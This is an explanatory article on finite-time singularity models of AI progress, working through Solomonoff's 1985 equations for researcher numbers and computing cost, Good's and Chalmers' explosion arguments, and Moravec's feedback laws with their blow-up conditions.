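# Finite-time singularity models of AI progress: feedback between computing power, researcher numbers and fixed investment

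## Background: feedback, growth curves and what a finite-time singularity is

A finite-time singularity model of AI progress is a set of equations in which artificial researchers improve the technology they run on, and some quantity, such as the size of the research community, exceeds every finite value by a definite date. That date is the finite-time singularity, and mathematicians say the solution "blows up" there. The blow-up is a property of the equations, and most of the disagreement is about how long, if at all, the world follows them.

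Ray Solomonoff published an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He had trained as a physicist and was one of the ten or so people at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where artificial intelligence got its name. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) credits him as the first to invent some basic ideas of algorithmic information theory, which measures the length of the shortest description of a piece of data.

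In his loop, money buys machines that do research, especially in computer science. Their research makes computing cheaper, so the same money buys more machines the next year. A fixed yearly budget therefore adds more machines to the research workforce each year, and the larger workforce makes the price of computing fall faster.

### Feedback and three kinds of growth

A feedback loop is positive when a change in a quantity causes more change in the same direction. For example, a larger animal population has more young, which makes the population larger still. The speed of this growth is a rate of change, the amount a quantity gains per unit of time, just as a car's speed is the rate of change of the distance it has covered. A differential equation gives the rate of change from the present state, and solving it means finding how the quantity must change over time for the equation to hold at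 every instant.

The simplest rule is a constant rate, which gives linear growth. If the rate is proportional to the quantity itself, growth is exponential, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. Kadanoff, in *Singularities and Blowups*, a 1997 column for *Physics Today*, took the example of a pollutant building up in the air. Call its concentration y. Under the exponential rule, dy/dt = ay with a constant, y gets as large as you like but is finite at every date. Now let the growth rate a rise in step with the concentration, so that a = by. The rule becomes dy/dt = by², and its solution is

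y(t) = 1 / (b(T − t)), where T = 1 / (b × the starting value of y).

As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and y grows without bound. Beyond T the formula gives negative concentrations, which are impossible. In the version of this equation in MathWorld's *Finite-Time Blow-Up*, b is 1 and the blow-up time is one divided by the starting value, so doubling the starting value halves the time to blow-up.

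The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. The linear one gains half a unit a year. The exponential one doubles every two years. The hyperbolic one follows Kadanoff's second rule with b = 1/4, and its successive doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months, and so on.

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
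| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 3.875 | 2.94 | 3.83 | 32 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

The last two columns are hard to tell apart for the first two years. After that, each hyperbolic doubling takes half of the time left before the end of year four. Infinitely many doublings fit into the four years because the doubling times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, add up to 4. The hyperbolic quantity has grown a millionfold by about two minutes before the end of year four, while the exponential one takes forty years to grow that much.

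In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The fraction need not be a half for the total time to be finite. Starting from a doubling that takes two years, the total is four years if each doubling takes half as long as the last, and 20 years if each takes 90% as long.

Super-exponential growth is a wider class than growth with a finite-time singularity. It covers any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising without bound, and some of it never reaches infinity in finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes 2 years, the second 1 year, the third two-thirds of a year, and the nth 2/n years. The curve eventually overtakes every exponential, but the total time, 2 + 1 + ⅔ + ½ + …, has no upper limit, so the curve is still finite at every date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that economics-inspired models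 of AI progress conflate these two kinds of growth because of a peculiarity of the equations they commonly use, in which everything that grows faster than exponentially also reaches infinity in finite time.

### Good's argument, and putting a clock on it

The best-known version of the idea of self-improving machines comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

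In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in a step that Good left implicit. A machine more intelligent than its human designers is better at design than they are. Since they could build it, it can build something more intelligent than they could, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems.

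Machines can also keep getting more intelligent without an explosion. If the first machine's successor is 10% better, the next is 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on forever, every machine improves on its maker, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good's argument includes neither the size of each improvement nor the time it takes, and a forecast needs both.

Chalmers calls the version that specifies times a "speed explosion", and it is logically independent of Good's. Suppose processors double in speed for every two years of design work, and human-level artificial designers do this work while running on the processors they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. This is the hyperbolic column of the table, and it requires later machines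 to be faster than the first but not more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the series in a 1996 essay, though Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the page obsolete and no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends. Chalmers also combines the two explosions. If each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. He adds that the known laws of physics rule out this outcome in the literal sense.

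The steady doubling in the speed explosion comes from Moore's law. Gordon Moore's original observation concerned the number of components on a chip, but in growth models the name usually means that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every so many years. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of hardware halves about every four years, so a dollar buys 1,000 times as much computing after roughly forty. In his model, a research community of constant size would produce this exponential growth. He also assumed that once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, doubling the size of the community, the halving time falls from four years to two.

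That assumption turns a price trend into a feedback loop. It states Moore's law in units of research effort instead of calendar years, so if effort grows, each doubling takes less calendar time. Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the speed explosion, but Solomonoff's 1985 equations describe something slightly different, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion" in a footnote. Solomonoff's designers get cheaper and therefore more numerous, while Yudkowsky's get faster. The arithmetic can be much the same, but a thousand researchers working side by side may not achieve as much as one researcher working a thousand times as fast, since some of them will duplicate each other's work.

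### Nine meanings of "singularity"

Outside mathematics the word has drifted a long way. Stanislaw Ulam, writing in 1958, recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the term into use in 1983. By 2010 it had so many senses that Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, drew up a list of nine:

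- accelerating change, meaning exponential or faster growth of technology;
- self-improving technology, where better technology speeds up the making of better technology;
- Good's intelligence explosion;
- the emergence of superintelligence, however it comes about;
- a prediction horizon, past which people today cannot foresee events;
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which artificial intelligences succeed humanity;
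- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes;
- an inflexion point, halfway up an S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow;
- infinite progress, where the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in finite time.

Some of these meanings conflict. Anyone who uses "singularity" for an inflexion point is predicting a slowdown, and only infinite progress is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Sandberg says that "few, if any" hold infinite progress to be plausible. He can think of one possible exception, Frank Tipler's theory about the final state of a collapsing universe. He complains that sharing the word has done harm, because critics assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

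Sandberg classifies Solomonoff's model under accelerating change, self-improving technology and infinite progress. The model's equations reach infinity at a finite date, but Solomonoff did not expect this to happen in the real world. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high" and thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely in the years before that date. This forecast can be checked and does not depend on growth becoming infinite.

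### What a model with an infinity in it is good for

In the same paper, Solomonoff gave the standard interpretation of such a result, which is that infinities in science usually mean the equations become less valid as they approach the infinity. Sandberg gives the example of Newtonian gravity, in which the pull between two point masses grows without limit as the distance between them goes to zero. Astronomers still use the theory to calculate orbits because planets stay far apart.

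A dripping tap is a closer parallel because the infinity occurs at a specific time. Surface tension squeezes the neck of fluid above a forming drop, and squeezes harder as the neck thins. In the equations, the neck's radius reaches zero at a particular place and moment. Real fluid consists of molecules, so the equations must fail slightly before then, but the drop still breaks off. Eggers and Fontelos, in *The role of self-similarity in singularities of PDE's* (2008), conclude more generally that a singularity can be a sign of missing physics and still point to a real event. Kadanoff says that one can sometimes continue the solution past the singularity, that this sometimes takes new physics, and that sometimes one can say nothing about what comes afterwards.

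Even the standard equations of fluid flow can develop a finite-time singularity, or blow-up. Forecasters use such equations step by step, feeding each result back in to get the next. Quanta Magazine's *Famous Fluid Equations Spring a Leak* explains that a blow-up is the point where this procedure yields an infinite value and cannot continue. Kadanoff listed as a classical unsolved problem whether this can happen in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations, which include it. Mathematicians at OpenAI have since shown that the Navier–Stokes equations sometimes blow up, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Two months later, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) noted a computer-checked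 proof of blow-up for the three-dimensional Euler equations with no outside force. Neither result is a reason to stop using the equations for practical calculations, such as the flow of air over a wing.

Economists have tended to be stricter about singularities. Sandberg describes growth theorists who choose their equations so that explosive growth cannot occur. One paper he quotes assumes that "infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible", adds a matching condition about the distant past, and concludes that knowledge can only grow exponentially. The premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion follows only if the equation has to hold for all time, a requirement nobody imposes on exponential models. Ord points out that real-world exponential growth generally turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, in which some limiting effect, such as overcrowding, is at first too small to notice.

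He expects hyperbolic growth to fail in the same way, and doubts that anyone in the field believes in the literal infinity. It would probably fail sooner than exponential growth, though not necessarily at a lower level. If the curves in the table had a ceiling of 1,000, the exponential curve would reach it after about twenty years, and the hyperbolic curve a day and a half before the end of year four. If actual growth followed the hyperbolic curve up to that ceiling, the hyperbolic model would have been accurate until then, while the exponential model would have predicted the thousandfold increase about sixteen years too late.

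This defence makes the infinity harmless, but it doesn't show that a given model is right before growth reaches the ceiling. Physicists can check a model of a breaking drop by filming one, whereas the plausibility of a growth model, Sandberg says, rests on how well it fits finite data from the past and present. Even a good fit can mislead. Several authors have fitted the size of the human population to a hyperbola, C/(T − t), which becomes infinite in year T. The curve fitted well for most of history, but the population has not followed it since 1970. A later version of the model limits how fast humans can reproduce, which removes the singularity.

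## Solomonoff's 1985 model: two equations and an infinity point

Solomonoff's five-page paper, published in a management journal, is mostly prose about milestones. He uses two equations to estimate how long machines will take to get far ahead of the world's computer scientists once they can match them. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls the result arguably the first formal mathematical model of the technological singularity.

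### From Dartmouth to Milestone G

Solomonoff divided the history of AI, past and future, into seven milestones.

| Milestone | What it is | Estimate in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth meeting of 1956 | Already past |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, covering learning, the invention of new concepts and the storage of knowledge | 1 to 50 years away, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
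| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with roughly a human's problem-solving ability in certain fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

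The dates depend on Milestone B, which Solomonoff called the most critical bottleneck. He thought too few people were working on general theory because the commercial success of expert systems (programs that apply a large store of specialist knowledge) had drawn bright graduate students into industrial work. The evidence on Milestone C was not encouraging either. Newell and Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a program that could solve any kind of problem, to improve its own methods. Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself.

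Hall doubts that the theory has to come first. Engineers built steam engines for a century before Carnot worked out the basic principles of thermodynamics, and Hall expects people to build working AI by trial and error before anyone has a theory that predicts how well a design will perform. Milestone B is also hard to recognize. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, identifies it with Solomonoff's own theory of induction combined with Leonid Levin's search method, both decades old. Hall regards the same line of work as the best attempt so far.

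Getting from Milestone E to Milestone F depends more on hardware than on ideas. Training the first very intelligent machine is expensive, but its owners can cheaply copy its memory into the next one. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were driving progress in computer science, so ten thousand copies of a Milestone E machine would have about the capacity of that community. He expected building them to take roughly ten years, since the price would keep halving every four years and the early copies would help build the later ones.

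The model's clock starts at Milestone F, when artificial researchers match the human community, and the equations estimate the time from there to G.

### The spending equation and the progress equation

Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, divided by the initial cost of machines equal in capacity to all the human computer scientists. If the price never changed, buying that much capacity would take one year with R = 1 and ten years with R = 0.1.

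The spending equation is

dc/dt = R x.

Spending adds researchers at the current price. If x doubles, the same budget adds twice as many each year. The model holds the number of humans constant, so all the growth in c comes from machines.

The progress equation is

d(ln x)/dt = k c.

The rate of change of ln x, the natural logarithm of x, is the proportional growth rate of x, so computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff calculated k from the price trend of his day, in which a community of size 1 had been doubling x every four years. This gives k = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733 a year.

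A community-year is a year of work by a community of size 1. Each doubling of x takes four community-years, however far x has already risen. A community of size 2 therefore doubles x in two years, and a community of size 100 does so in about two weeks.

Solomonoff's equations start with c = 1 and a four-year doubling, which doesn't match his own account of Milestone F. At that point humans and machines together make a community of size 2, so the halving time should already be two years. Sandberg resolves this by reading the start as Milestone E, the arrival of near-human machines, before which computers add little to the community. One could also keep the start at F and leave humans out of c. With R = 0.1, starting from c = 2 instead of c = 1 brings the infinity point forward from 11.0 years to 8.4.

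### Where the square comes from

Each equation contains a quantity that the other one governs. Dividing one by the other gets rid of time and leaves a direct relation between c and x. Since a small change in ln x is the same as dx/x, the progress equation is also dx/dt = k c x, and so

dc/dx = R x / (k c x) = R / (k c).

Multiplying out gives k c dc = R dx. Adding up both sides from the start, where c and x are both 1, gives

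k(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1).

This fixes how large the community must be for any given price of computing, whatever the date. Solving it for R x and putting the result into the spending equation leaves a single equation for the size of the community:

dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R.

If R is zero, the right-hand side is zero at c = 1, and the community never grows. Human researchers keep halving the price of computing every four years, but nobody buys any machines. If R is positive, however small, the community starts to grow and c rises above 1. From then on, the squared term is positive and increasing. Once c is well above 1, neither R nor the −1 makes much difference, and the equation is approximately dc/dt = (k/2)c². This is Kadanoff's rule for the pollutant, with b = k/2, and under it c reaches infinity at a finite date. Any positive budget R leads to this blow-up, and the size of the budget affects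 when it happens.

The feedback in Solomonoff's model is weaker than in the usual retelling. Ord, who calls it a "nice toy model", retells it as the speed explosion, with no budget. In that version, all the digital researchers speed up whenever chips do, so doubling the speed of computing doubles the research effort. In Solomonoff's equations, a machine keeps the capacity it had when bought, and only new purchases benefit from lower prices. Late in the process, c grows as the square root of x, so computing has to get four times cheaper for the community to double. The model still reaches infinity in finite time despite this weaker feedback.

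Breaking the link shows how much work it does. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, summarises the model as one in which computing power per dollar "itself grows exponentially". If it simply did that, doubling every four years no matter how many researchers there were, the spending equation would give

c = 1 + (R/k)(e^(kt) − 1),

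which is ordinary exponential growth with no infinity in it. With R = 0.1, the community would be 4.3 times its starting size after eleven years, and it would take almost thirty years to grow a hundredfold. With the link in place, it grows a hundredfold in just under eleven.

### How long until infinity

To find the date of the blow-up, which Solomonoff called the infinity point, turn the combined equation upside down. The time needed for each small gain in c is dc divided by k(c² − 1)/2 + R. Adding up these times from c = 1 to infinity gives a finite total, because they shrink like 1/c² as the community grows. The total, T, is

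T = 2 arctan(a) / (k a), with a = √(2R/k − 1), if R is greater than k/2;

T = ln((1 + b)/(1 − b)) / (k b), with b = √(1 − 2R/k), if R is smaller than k/2.

The formula for T changes form at R = k/2, about 0.087, but both versions approach 2/k, or 11.5 years, as R nears that value. For R = 0.1, 2R/k is 1.154, so a is 0.393 and its arctangent is 0.374. Then T is 2 × 0.374 / (0.1733 × 0.393), or 11.0 years.

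| R | Years to infinity, from the formula | Years printed in the 1985 paper | Rise in x by the time c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.52 | 4.62 | 870-fold |
| 0.1 | 11.00 | 11.11 | 8,700-fold |
| 0.01 | 21.38 | 21.51 | 87,000-fold |
| 0.001 | 33.9 | not given | 870,000-fold |

The printed times, which Sandberg repeats in his survey, all exceed the exact ones by 0.10 to 0.13 years, though this doesn't affect Solomonoff's argument. Solomonoff doesn't explain how he calculated them, but he probably stepped through the equation numerically, a hundredth of a year at a time, using the growth rate from the beginning of each step. That method always lags behind an accelerating curve, and here the lag would be about a tenth of a year.

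The table shows that the size of the budget matters surprisingly little. Cutting it from 1 to 0.1 delays the infinity point by 6.5 years, the next tenfold cut adds 10.4, and the one after that adds 12.5. As the budget shrinks further, the delay per tenfold cut approaches 13.3 years, which is the time human researchers alone need to make computing ten times cheaper. A tiny budget hardly affects research at first, but after 13.3 years of falling prices it buys as much computing as a budget ten times as large would have bought at the start.

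Large budgets don't bring the infinity point much closer either. With R = 10, enough to buy the equivalent of ten human communities in the first year at starting prices, it is still 1.6 years away. For very large budgets, T falls only as one over the square root of R, so spending a hundred times more cuts the wait to about a tenth.

The pace of research has a proportionally larger effect. At R = 0.1, the wait is 11.0 years if a community of size 1 takes four years to double x. It would rise to 17.2 years if doubling took eight years, and fall to 6.9 if doubling took two.

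With a smaller budget, though, computing must become much cheaper before the community reaches a given size, because the relation between c and x makes the required rise in x inversely proportional to R. For the community to reach a hundred times its original size, computing must become about 870 times cheaper at R = 1 and about 870,000 times cheaper at R = 0.001. A small budget adds only a few decades to the wait because the model puts no limit on how cheap computing can get.

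### Ten million dollars a year

Solomonoff illustrated the equations with a budget in dollars. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of one human brain would cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. He expected prices to fall a thousandfold over forty years, so in 2025 the machines would cost $10,000 each, or $100 million in total. He took this as the starting point for his equations.

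Spending continues from 2025 at $10 million a year. That is a tenth of the cost of matching the human community, so R = 0.1 and the infinity point comes about 11 years later, around 2036. But the 2025 date depends only on the price of hardware. The 11-year countdown also can't start without a Milestone E machine worth copying, and Solomonoff estimated that Milestone B alone could take until 2035.

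For R = 0.1 the size of the community at time t is

c = a / tan(k a (T − t)/2),

with the same a and T as before. The table follows it through the eleven years. The fourth column gives the improvement that human researchers would have achieved without any machines.

| Years since start | Community, c | Computing per dollar, x | x with human researchers only | Price of one brain-equivalent machine |
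|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.19 | $8,300 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | $4,200 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 12.9 | 4.0 | $780 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 116 | 5.7 | $86 |
| 10.88 | 100 | 8,700 | 6.6 | $1.15 |

For the first few years, an observer would have trouble noticing anything unusual. After one year a dollar buys 20% more computing, compared with 19% if human researchers had worked alone. The community takes 5.3 years to double, nearly half of the 11 years before the infinity point, and the rest of the growth happens in the remaining 5.7 years.

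The tangent of a small angle is nearly equal to the angle, so c is close to 2/(k × time left) towards the end. This approximation doesn't depend on the budget, R. For any R, the community reaches 100 about six weeks before the infinity point and 1,000 about four days before it.

By the time c reaches 100, total spending is only about $109 million. That would have bought about 11,000 brain-equivalents at the 2025 price, but in the model it has bought 990,000. Hall objects that a hyperbolic model consumes infinite physical resources in a finite time. In his retelling, researchers buy a fixed amount of machinery for each round of improvement, so their yearly spending grows without limit as the rounds get shorter. The objection doesn't apply to a fixed yearly budget. In Solomonoff's model, total spending at the infinity point is $110 million, and the computing power that each dollar buys becomes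 infinite.

Solomonoff's Milestone G is the hundredfold community, which he thought very likely before the infinity point. He asked the reader to imagine the products of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons and computers, all arriving in a single year. He wrote that new technology had usually come slowly enough for people to adjust, and that even then they had sometimes used it very badly. He hoped the machines would help by explaining each new technology in terms people could follow and by predicting the results of social policies. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology they could not understand even with such help.

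Taken literally, the equations leave even less time to adjust than this suggests, because the community stays below a hundred times its original size until the last six weeks. They also require less research than one might expect. An 8,700-fold improvement is about 13 doublings, which at four community-years each is 52 years of work by the original human community. About half of that work is done in the year before c reaches 100.

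### What has to go on being true

Solomonoff considered the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing the critical part of the equations. Up to 1985, that fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors, then integrated circuits, then large-scale integrated circuits. He could see several new technologies on the horizon that seemed able to reduce the cost by several more orders of magnitude. For those beyond the horizon, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

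His example depends heavily on that faith. Computing has to get 1,000 times cheaper between 1985 and the start of the clock, then another 8,700 times cheaper before Milestone G, a total of almost seven orders of magnitude. If x stopped improving after rising a hundredfold from its value at the start of the clock, the community would be just under eleven times its original size at that point and would grow only linearly from then on.

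The spending equation rests on three further assumptions: the budget never changes, machines start work as soon as someone pays for them, and they never wear out. The constant budget is probably cautious, since anyone who saw such returns would want to invest more. The other two assumptions speed up growth.

In the progress equation, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Later doublings of x are no harder than earlier ones, and x has no upper limit. A discovery lowers the price of computing immediately, without the need for a new chip factory. Ord objects that sustaining Moore's law has taken growing amounts of labour and capital, and that manufacturers face practical limits on how quickly they can introduce a new generation of chips.

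Sandberg notes that the model describes one technological community, not technological growth in general, though he finds it plausible that such a rapid rise in x would profoundly affect society. The equations leave out medicine, energy and the wider economy. They also assume that each unit of capacity always does the same amount of research, so they don't represent machines becoming more intelligent.

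### Two afterthoughts

Solomonoff added two second thoughts to the paper, which he expected to partly cancel each other. One was that he might have underestimated the 1985 cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10. If so, the ten thousand machines would cost between $300 million and $1 billion in 2025. A budget of $10 million a year would then give an R between 0.033 and 0.01, and the infinity point would come 15.5 to 21.4 years after 2025 instead of 11. Underestimating the hardware cost delays the infinity point relatively little, for the same reason that a small budget does.

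The other was that he had probably overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community, by at least as large a factor and probably by much more. Two scientists working more or less independently get about twice as much done as one. They get far more done if they communicate very well, but they have to communicate mostly in words, which carry little information, and neither has good access to ideas the other can't verbalise. The parts of a single large machine could share everything quickly and in full detail. Solomonoff therefore expected that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n.

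If the two corrections were the same size, R would go back to 0.1 and the wait to 11 years. But correcting the hardware price only changes R. If output grows faster than capacity, the progress equation has the wrong form, because the growth rate of x should rise more than in proportion to c. Later economists' models mostly change this equation in the opposite direction. In the standard equation that Ord takes from growth theory, the exponent on the number of researchers, λ, is at most 1, and it falls below 1 when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work or struggle to coordinate.

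## Which feedback laws reach infinity in finite time

In Solomonoff's equations, the research community ends up growing at a rate proportional to the square of its size, so it reaches infinity in finite time. Other models assume stronger or weaker feedback, and some have no such singularity.

The simplest way to vary the strength is to change the power. Let y be a quantity that starts at 1 and obeys

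dy/dt = y^p,

with time in units that make the initial growth rate 100% per unit. If p = 1, the percentage growth rate never changes and y = e^t, an ordinary exponential. If p is below 1, growth is slower than that. With p = ½, for instance, y eventually grows as the square of the elapsed time. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate is y^(p−1), and every doubling of y multiplies it by the same factor. Growth is therefore hyperbolic, and y reaches infinity at t = 1/(p − 1).

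### A small excess over one

The roboticist Hans Moravec had expected squared feedback to be tame, and was surprised to find a singularity in it. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, so that its excess over 1 is 1/n. The solution is then

y = (n / (n − t))^n,

which becomes infinite at t = n. A larger n pushes the date further away, but the singularity vanishes only when the exponent is exactly 1, where the formula turns into e^t.

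The table gives this in years, assuming an initial growth rate that would double y every four years if it stayed constant, as in Solomonoff's price trend. One unit of time is then 5.8 years.

| Exponent | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to infinity | Years to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.1 | 93% | 58 | 43 |
| 1.01 | 99.3% | 577 | 74 |
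| 1 | 100% | never | 80 |

With an exponent of 2, y reaches a million times its starting value only three minutes before it becomes infinite. With an exponent of 1.01, y takes almost six centuries to become infinite, and halfway there it has already grown by a factor of about 10^30. Any physical limit would stop the growth long before the singularity, and y reaches a million times its starting value only about five years sooner than it would under plain exponential growth. An exponent barely above 1 therefore produces a singularity that has almost no bearing on what anybody would observe.

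Solomonoff's model appears in this table twice. Late in the process, the community c follows a law with exponent 2. Computing power per dollar, x, follows a law with exponent 1.5, because dx/dt = k c x and c then grows as the square root of x. Both quantities reach infinity at the same time.

### Adding up the time

Feedback need not follow a power law. Suppose the rate is some other function of the present level, dy/dt = f(y). A small gain dy takes a time dy/f(y), so the time needed to climb from the starting value to infinity is

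T = ∫ dy / f(y), taken from the starting value to infinity.

The same calculation gave the date of Solomonoff's infinity point. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) gives the general rule. If f is reasonably smooth and is positive at every level from the starting value up, the solution blows up if and only if the integral is finite, and the integral equals the blow-up time. f must be positive because growth can never pass a level where f is zero, which is why Solomonoff's community never starts to grow when R = 0.

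Mathematicians name such tests after Osgood, who used a similar integral in 1898 to show when an equation has only one solution. *Sharp uniqueness conditions for one-dimensional, autonomous ordinary differential equations* (2018) explains that if the integral of 1/f is infinite close to zero, a quantity that starts at zero can never leave it. For the growth models, the relevant integral is over large values of the quantity.

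The law f(y) = y ln y produces no singularity, although it grows faster than y. It grows more slowly than any power of y with exponent above 1. If u = ln y, then du = dy/y, and the integral becomes ∫ du/u = ln u, which has no upper limit. The law for u is du/dt = u. Starting from y = e, where u = 1, u grows exponentially as e^t, so y = exp(e^t), which is a double exponential.

Squaring the logarithm, so that f(y) = y (ln y)², makes y reach infinity in finite time. With u = ln y, the integral ∫ dy/f(y) becomes ∫ du/u², which equals 1 from u = 1 to infinity. The solution is y = exp(1/(1 − t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

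Under y ln y, the percentage growth rate is ln y, which rises by the same amount with every doubling. The nth doubling therefore takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and the total time grows without limit. With the squared logarithm, the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n², so the total is finite. If the first doubling takes two years, the series is roughly 2 + ½ + 2/9 + ⅛ and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years.

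The next table compares four laws that all start at y = 1 with a rate of 1. Moravec used 1 + ln y in place of ln y so that the growth rate would not start at zero.

| Time | y(1 + ln y) | y(1 + ln y)² | y² | e^(y−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 8,100 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 5.4 | about 10^43 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 0.999 | 5.6 | about 10^434 | 1,000 | 7.9 |
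| 1 | 5.6 | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |

The three laws with a singularity reach it at the same moment, but their curves differ greatly before then, so a singularity is a poor guide to how high a curve is at any earlier time. Ord notes that y (ln y)² produces faster growth than any hyperbola but is less "explosive", because less of the growth falls in the final moment, while the exponential law lags behind every hyperbola until the last instant. At t = 0.9 the exponential law is even behind y(1 + ln y), which has no singularity.

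A small change to a feedback law can determine whether it reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec added a further factor, the logarithm of the logarithm, and got triple-exponential growth without a singularity. Raising that last factor to any power above 1 brought the singularity back. He kept adding layers of logarithms and wondered whether the limit might be a function "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

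Ord thinks real feedback could fall in this gap. If there are y artificial researchers, and each contributes in proportion to ln y because researchers learn a little from one another, their total contribution is proportional to y ln y. He concedes that the gap is narrow, and that duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily move growth outside it.

The borderline is so fine that it is hard to detect a coming singularity from data. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, apply the integral test to a measure of AI capability, I. They show that if dI/dt is always at least a·I^p, with p above 1, then I reaches infinity no later than time I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)), where I(0) is the starting capability. They propose estimating the exponent from the percentage increase in the rate of progress when capability rises by 1%.

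But the inequality has to hold at every level up to infinity, and data cover only a finite range. The law y ln y has a local exponent of 1 + 1/ln y, which is always above 1 but falls towards 1 as y grows. Its local exponent at y = 1,000 is 1.145, the same as that of the law y (ln y)² at y = 1,000,000, so a measured exponent of 1.145 could come from either law. Ord concludes that an exponent above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion, but cannot confirm one without strong assumptions about the form of the law.

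Jafari and colleagues also use the test as a safety target, with controls that keep the integral infinite and so rule out a blow-up. That condition is a weak guarantee of manageable growth. The law y(1 + ln y) satisfies it, yet takes y from 1 to almost 200 million in three units of time, while an exponential with the same start grows by a factor of 20.

### Moravec's knowledge and speed

The rival models of AI progress differ mainly in which of these laws they adopt. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, related the world's knowledge, W, to the speed and memory of computers, V. He first assumed V = e^W, so that each added piece of knowledge multiplies computer performance. He reasoned that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. A better algorithm may need half the computation, a better machine organisation may get twice the computation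 from the same number of logic gates, and a better circuit technology may fit twice as many gates into the same space.

If a constant number of unaided humans add to W at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, which is Moore's law. If humans continue at that rate and computers contribute in proportion to their speed, then

dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives dV/dt = V + V².

The V term is the humans' contribution to growth, and the V² term is the computers'. While V is small, growth looks like ordinary Moore's law. The two contributions are equal at V = 1, and V reaches infinity exactly one of the old doubling times later, which is four years on Solomonoff's trend.

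Moravec thought his starting assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge takes computation. He weakened the link between knowledge and speed, replacing e^W with exp(√W) and then with exp(W^¼). In both cases speed still became infinite in finite time. If computers do all the research and W starts at zero, the integral test gives infinite speed at t = 1 for the original assumption, t = 2 for the square root and t = 24 for the fourth root.

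Growth slowed to an exponential only when he reduced the link to V = W. With V = W², the singularity returned. He justified the square with the plausible assumption that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. With the human contribution included, the equation is dW/dt = 1 + W². Its solution, W = tan t, becomes infinite at t = π/2, about 1.6.

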